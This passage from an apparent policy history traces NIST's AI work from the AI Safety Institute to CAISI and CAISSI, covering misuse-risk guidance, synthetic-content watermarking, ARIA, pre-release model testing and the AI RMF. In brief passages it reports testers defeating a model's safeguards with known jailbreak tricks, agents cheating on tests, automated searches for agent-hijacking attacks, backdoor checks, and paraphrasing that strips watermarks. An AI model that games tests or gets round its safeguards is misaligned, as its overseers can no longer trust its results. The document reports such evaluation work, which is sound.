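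Ball was also right about the safeguards, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. But this would be true however the institute had worded its advice. The two sides disagreed about whether the loss of those safeguards should count against releasing a model. Ball's main evidence that it should not was that no major security incident since the institute's founding had required open-source AI. This is decent evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024 but weak evidence about more capable ones, which were the institute's main concern. If the next model does make such an incident possible, its developer cannot recall the weights.

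The institute answered most of the criticism in a new draft on 15 January 2025, two weeks after Locascio had left. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits comments from more than 70 experts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses marginal risk to define the scope of the whole document, and the title of its objective on theft includes the words "if necessary". Developers who plan to publish weights can first offer the model through an online service and watch what happens. The new draft also sets out roles for cloud providers, app stores and others, and has long new appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks. The institute adopted, almost word for word, the list of details that Stanford HAI had proposed for reproducibility. The AI Alliance said NIST had accepted many of its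 recommendations.

The revision also softened the guidance, though this attracted less notice. The July draft included a separate practice of identifying an unacceptable level of risk, with a threshold for every threat profile. In January the institute replaced this with matching capabilities to suitable safeguards in light of the organisation's "risk tolerances". The July draft listed modifying, delaying or cancelling a risky release as options for developers to consider, but the January version omits cancelling. The text still includes halting development as a response to the risk of theft. Even so, a developer who followed the new version would have less need to write down in advance what would make it stop. In its comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) welcomed the clearer statement of scope and noted that the guidelines would not help developers prevent bias or unlawful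 discrimination.

Locascio told Lucas in May that NIST was on target to meet all its deadlines under the order. In October she listed the July draft among five products that NIST had "successfully delivered". NIST published that draft on the due date, but the version that replaced it six months later was still a draft.

### Synthetic content and global standards

NIST published the final version of AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, on 20 November 2024 (NIST, 2025). It surveys technical methods, mainly watermarks, provenance data and detection software, for companies that generate or distribute AI-made images, sound, video and text. It imposes no requirements on them.

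A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary writing of 200 words should contain about 100, and would contain 130 or more by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The same proportion in a short message is weak evidence, because 13 or more out of 20 comes up by chance about one time in eight. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal by replacing favoured words. Image watermarks are tiny changes to the pixels, which heavy editing or another AI model can remove.

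Provenance data record who made a file, what tool they used and how they edited it. This record is attached to the file, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering with the record, but a screenshot does not include the record. A signed record also shows only where a picture came from, so a genuine photograph can still have a false caption. Detection software looks for traces that AI generators leave, so it does not need the creator's cooperation, but it makes mistakes and tends to become less accurate as new generators appear.

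These methods are most useful for honest creators who want to prove where their work came from. They are much weaker against forgers, who can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that something is real.

AI 100-5, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, was one of the three documents NIST finished in July. It calls for American companies, researchers and officials to work with other countries on voluntary consensus standards, and to involve more disciplines and nations. NIST sorted possible subjects by how ready the science was, and listed terminology among those ready for standards immediately. That order makes sense for a measurement agency because a standard written too early can lock in a bad test for years.

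### ARIA and the agreements with the companies

In May 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to study what happens when people use an AI model, whereas most tests examine the model on its own. Reva Schwartz, a NIST researcher who had also worked on the generative AI profile, led the programme. ARIA has three levels. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail or break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users work with it under fairly normal conditions, and assessors look at what those users got from it.

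The pilot used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. One system had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which tested whether an application can protect information from users who want it. Others planned meals for people with particular needs or gave travel directions. These tasks let NIST study failures without putting anyone at risk, but they were less realistic, since someone seeking spoilers is less determined than a criminal. The pilot was therefore mainly a trial of the testing method, and a good score could not show that a model was safe from serious misuse.

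The institute relied on the companies for access to the most advanced models. On 29 August it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, each setting up a framework for it to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, quotes only Kelly, not Locascio.

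The companies had joined voluntarily, and the institute could give them feedback but could not block a release. The voluntary arrangement gave a small agency early access without waiting for a law, but it also made the institute depend on the goodwill of the companies it was testing. Locascio saw closeness to industry as a strength. In December she told a reporter that NIST had a "pretty seamless relationship" with companies and wanted to help the technology thrive while making sure that people could trust it (Basu 2024, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*). Those aims usually fit together, but they would conflict if a test revealed a serious problem shortly before a launch, and the agreements left the decision about whether to release to the company.

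That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They compared each with earlier models on tasks in biology, cyberattack and software development. Sonnet did somewhat better than the earlier models at software work, and o1 solved some cryptography problems that none of them had. The testers also tried to defeat Sonnet's built-in safeguards using publicly known tricks, and usually succeeded.

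The institutes called these findings preliminary because they had limited time, and they did not judge whether either model was safe to release. They published their reports in November and December, after each model had gone on sale. The tests showed that a government team could get access to an unreleased model and produce useful results in a few weeks. The finding on safeguards was probably the most important for policy, because it suggested that refusals alone would not stop a determined user from using a model's dangerous capabilities.

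### National security and the international network

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, gave the institute a larger role. Five days later, Locascio presented the memorandum's requirements to NIST's outside advisory committee in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024). The institute would be the main point of contact with companies for testing frontier models, and would coordinate with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Within 180 days it had to test at least two models before their release, issue detailed guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Its first annual report to the president's national security adviser was due within 270 days.

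Those periods ended in April and July 2025, well after the next president would take office. The memorandum also moved the institute further from NIST's usual way of working, because outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. There are good reasons to keep tests about weapons secret, but the public then has to take the results on trust.

In the same presentation, Locascio described Kelly's institute, which got most of the public attention, as one of three pillars of NIST's work on AI. The others were the AI Innovation Lab, which looked after the AI RMF and ARIA, and the use of AI in NIST's own measurement research, for instance on new materials.

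On 20 November the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to carry out the national security work. The institute chaired it, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. In its July draft, the institute had raised the problem that the expertise needed to judge some weapons risks is scarce and closely guarded, and the taskforce was a sensible answer. The Energy Department's laboratories employ people who know how nuclear weapons work, and the institute could not have hired such experts itself.

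The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that day and the next. Raimondo had announced the plan in May. She wanted the rules for AI "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", in the words of the Department of Commerce release. Locascio had made much the same argument about technical standards a year earlier. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the network's first chair. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

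Members had also tried out a joint test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, covering general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Small differences in how each country ran the test could change the scores, so the exercise was meant as much to agree on a method as to rate the model. This was the part of the network's work closest to the measurement work NIST had done since 1901. Locascio had listed the meeting among NIST's next steps in October, but Raimondo and Kelly led it publicly.

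## Locascio at ANSI, and the fate of the framework and the institute, 2025 and 2026

By the time the international network met in November 2024, Locascio had arranged to leave NIST. The board of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) elected her president and chief executive on 7 October, according to ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024). That was four weeks before Donald Trump won the presidential election, so his victory cannot explain her decision. In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST director to exit in January* (2024), a Commerce spokesperson said she would keep leading NIST's "extensive work in AI, including the U.S. AI Safety Institute" until she left. She departed on 28 December, and Charles Romine became acting director, according to a NIST newsletter (2025).

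NIST is a government agency with laboratories, while ANSI is a private non-profit whose members include companies, government agencies, professional societies and consumer groups. ANSI accredits the American organisations that write standards, checking that they work openly and let every interested party take part. It also brings people together to work out which standards a new technology needs, and represents the United States in ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, where each country has one vote. ANSI does not test AI models, and its standards are voluntary.

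### Locascio's case for standards after NIST

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, ANSI (2025) recommended that the plan take account of the AI RMF's flexible, voluntary approach. It also asked the government to keep working on cross-industry standards, including those for safety, security and bias. ANSI was writing on behalf of the whole American standards community, not for Locascio personally, but its position matches what she had argued at NIST.

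ANSI went further than NIST by listing "acceptable risks" among the subjects that private standards should address. NIST had declined to define acceptable risk in the framework. A committee of medical device specialists could probably set a sensible error limit for a diagnostic system, which a general framework cannot do, but the manufacturers of those systems would have seats on the committee.

Locascio's own statements since then have been mostly about economic competition. In October 2025 she was due to open an event on a draft of the new US Standards Strategy, which ANSI has updated every five years since 2000, according to CSIS's *A U.S. Standards Strategy for the 21st Century* (2025). In *Who Sets the Standard?*, a February 2026 podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology, she called the strategy "a rallying cry". She said some countries were flooding standards committees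 with politically motivated proposals that might not be technically sound. She also complained that Europe was starting to dictate the content of standards, and feared that the United States, Europe and China would end up with separate standards and a broken global economy.

In 2023 Locascio told Congress that global standards should reflect the values of the United States and its partners. In 2026 she put more weight on a fair process in which the best technical argument wins. The two positions are compatible, because the values she lists are mostly about procedure, such as openness and transparency. She still wanted American delegates to persuade other countries, and she said openly that whoever writes a standard first gains a commercial advantage.

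She also said in the interview that it was "universally untrue" that standards impede innovation. That was too strong, and she soon qualified it, explaining that a country could manipulate a standard for 6G mobile networks to lock out competitors. Her better argument, which applied her maxim about measurement from the framework's launch, was that a start-up can test its product against a performance standard to prove its claims to an investor and see where the product needs to improve.

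At ANSI's summit in Denver in July 2026, she described standards as the "connective tissue that lets an AI system be evaluated, an agent be governed". She said their purpose was to let customers buy, capital flow and industries form, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). In 2023 she had argued that measurement would build public trust, which would lead to adoption. Her 2026 argument mostly replaces the public with customers and investors. This makes it stronger, because a buyer can act directly on a test result.

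She again emphasized the long view that October, when the think tank CSIS hosted her for its *Standards and Statecraft*, billed as a case that American leadership in standards "requires playing the long game". She has said less about the organizations she left, and in the February interview she mentioned neither the AI RMF nor the AI Safety Institute.

The private standards system has taken up some of the institute's subject matter. In June 2026 INCITS, a standards developer that ANSI accredits, invited participants to help write a framework for the distinctive risks of frontier AI, such as assistance with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Speakers in Denver discussed using capability thresholds and threat modelling where data on real harm do not yet exist, much as the institute had proposed in its 2024 draft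 on misuse. A consensus standard could outlast a change of president more easily than a government draft can, but it needs the agreement of many of the companies it is meant to restrain.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The institute survived because the order had never mentioned it, but it lost most of the instructions it had been set up to carry out. Kelly left in February. That month news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, which threatened the institute in particular because it was barely a year old.

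On 3 June Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

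This is a poor description of the institute, which could not regulate anyone and whose main draft was about deliberate misuse, not political speech. Lutnick gave no examples. A more plausible worry is that voluntary guidance would become binding rules. Biden had ordered officials to take steps toward that for critical infrastructure, but Trump had already revoked the order.

Lutnick's list of tasks kept much of the old work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines, and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, assess how the United States compared with its competitors, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It would work with NIST's staff to pursue American "dominance" of international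 AI standards.

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the new label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about the technology. The centre's duties hardly changed. The list on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

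### Agreements, tests and guidance

On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of fulfilling it. Testers can use these versions to measure that capability directly, instead of spending their limited time getting past the safeguards.

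CAISI's main role in federal access to unreleased models is through these agreements, which remain voluntary. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

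Other projects from Locascio's time also continued. In a March 2026 presentation to its outside advisers, NIST (2026) reported that CAISI still chaired the TRAINS taskforce on national security testing and that the consortium had more than 290 members. NIST later relaunched the consortium with six task groups and a focus on innovation and adoption. NIST's list of AI news also includes a joint exercise with the British institute and a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI when the government buys it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also continues, but its members, like Lutnick, have dropped the word "safety", and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

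Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025 and published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

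Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This result is worrying for safeguards but less informative about danger, because a model's score does not measure how much further a novice would get with the model than with a textbook and a search engine.

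CAISI's latest draft guidance covers how to measure that difference, known as uplift. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In October the centre also joined NSA (2026) and other agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI incidents. Earlier publications covered automated evaluations, the statistics of test results and the monitoring of models after release. CAISI also studied how AI agents cheat on tests, and built a system that automatically searches for attacks that can hijack an agent.

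Those who say the institute's work survived have a strong case. The centre has agreements with five major developers, compared with the institute's two, and tests for many of the same dangers. Even the narrowing towards national security began under Biden, whose October 2024 memorandum gave the institute a national security role.

The argument that its purpose changed rests on the aims of its testing. In March 2026 CAISI listed five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Kelly had also wanted AI adopted widely, but she presented safety as the way to achieve that. In the new list, security is one aim among several commercial and strategic ones. A centre with those aims has less reason to publicise a serious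 flaw in an American model than in a Chinese one.

Its published work is consistent with that worry but does not prove it. The individual models named in NIST's recent evaluation announcements are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, while American developers receive their results confidentially. There is an ordinary explanation for this. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without an agreement, but an American company may insist on confidentiality before it hands over an unreleased model. In August 2026, however, ABC News reported that members of Congress had begun asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The centre kept publishing guidance after that, so the halt applied to test results in particular.

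### A centre without a statute

Raimondo had created the institute without an act of Congress, so Lutnick could remake it without one. The AI RMF is better protected, because Congress told NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act to support a voluntary framework. An administration can rewrite the framework, but it cannot cancel that duty without Congress.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that officials would alter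 or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills in 2024 to give the institute a legal basis, but neither became law. A Senate bill, S. 3952, followed in February 2026. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had sought more money for the institute in 2024. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

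Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the centre's purpose, but it would not guarantee a budget or a director willing to publish bad news.

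For 2026 Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In budget slides from June, NIST (2026) gave the 2026 figure as $11 million and said the administration wanted $28 million for 2027, still well short of the $40.1 million Biden requested for 2025. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which would give more reason for concern to the members of Congress who worried in 2024 that AI would crowd out NIST's core work.

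### The framework: revision, law and evidence

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan attributed slow AI adoption in many sectors partly to a lack of clear governance and standards for reducing risk, according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). Locascio had made a similar point to Congress. But the plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF.

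These deletions would leave most of the framework intact, including its four functions and its voluntary character. They would have some practical effect, however, because under one of its 19 categories, organisations are meant to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their work on AI risk. A hospital that dropped this category might be less likely to notice that its diagnostic system fails for patients with disabilities, unless it caught the problem when assessing the system's fairness.

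In March 2026, eight months after the plan, NIST still listed a revised framework among its future work. At the end of September, its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had a new title but still listed the AI RMF, together with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

Texas has given NIST's guidance legal weight. Under the state's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026 in which to change this. A 2024 Colorado law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, offered a defence to companies that followed the AI RMF or a comparable standard. Legislators then postponed the law from February to June 2026 and kept debating whether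 to replace it, so the provision is weak evidence of what companies have to do now, though it is good evidence of what legislators thought of the framework in 2024. Obernolte has also been drafting a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override many state AI laws.

Biden's requirements for federal agencies drew partly on the framework, and Trump's budget office replaced them in April 2025. The framework's influence on companies is harder to trace. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* says that technical standards cite the framework and that NIST has published tables matching it to other frameworks. ANSI says that international standards reflect elements of it. A company may therefore follow much of the framework through an international standard without mentioning NIST, so any count of the framework's users is unreliable.

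None of this is evidence that using the framework reduces harm. A legal defence gives companies a reason to review their systems, and some reviews will find faults that would otherwise have hurt people, but it also gives companies a reason to produce paperwork without fixing faulty systems. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to compare failures at organisations that use the framework with failures at similar ones that do not. The figures NIST gave its advisers in March 2026, such as more than 1,700 registrations for a webinar on AI standards, measure interest.

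Independent evidence on the systems themselves is also scarce. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* argued that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. That claim overlooks the government's own tests, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system cannot use results that CAISI shares only with the developer.
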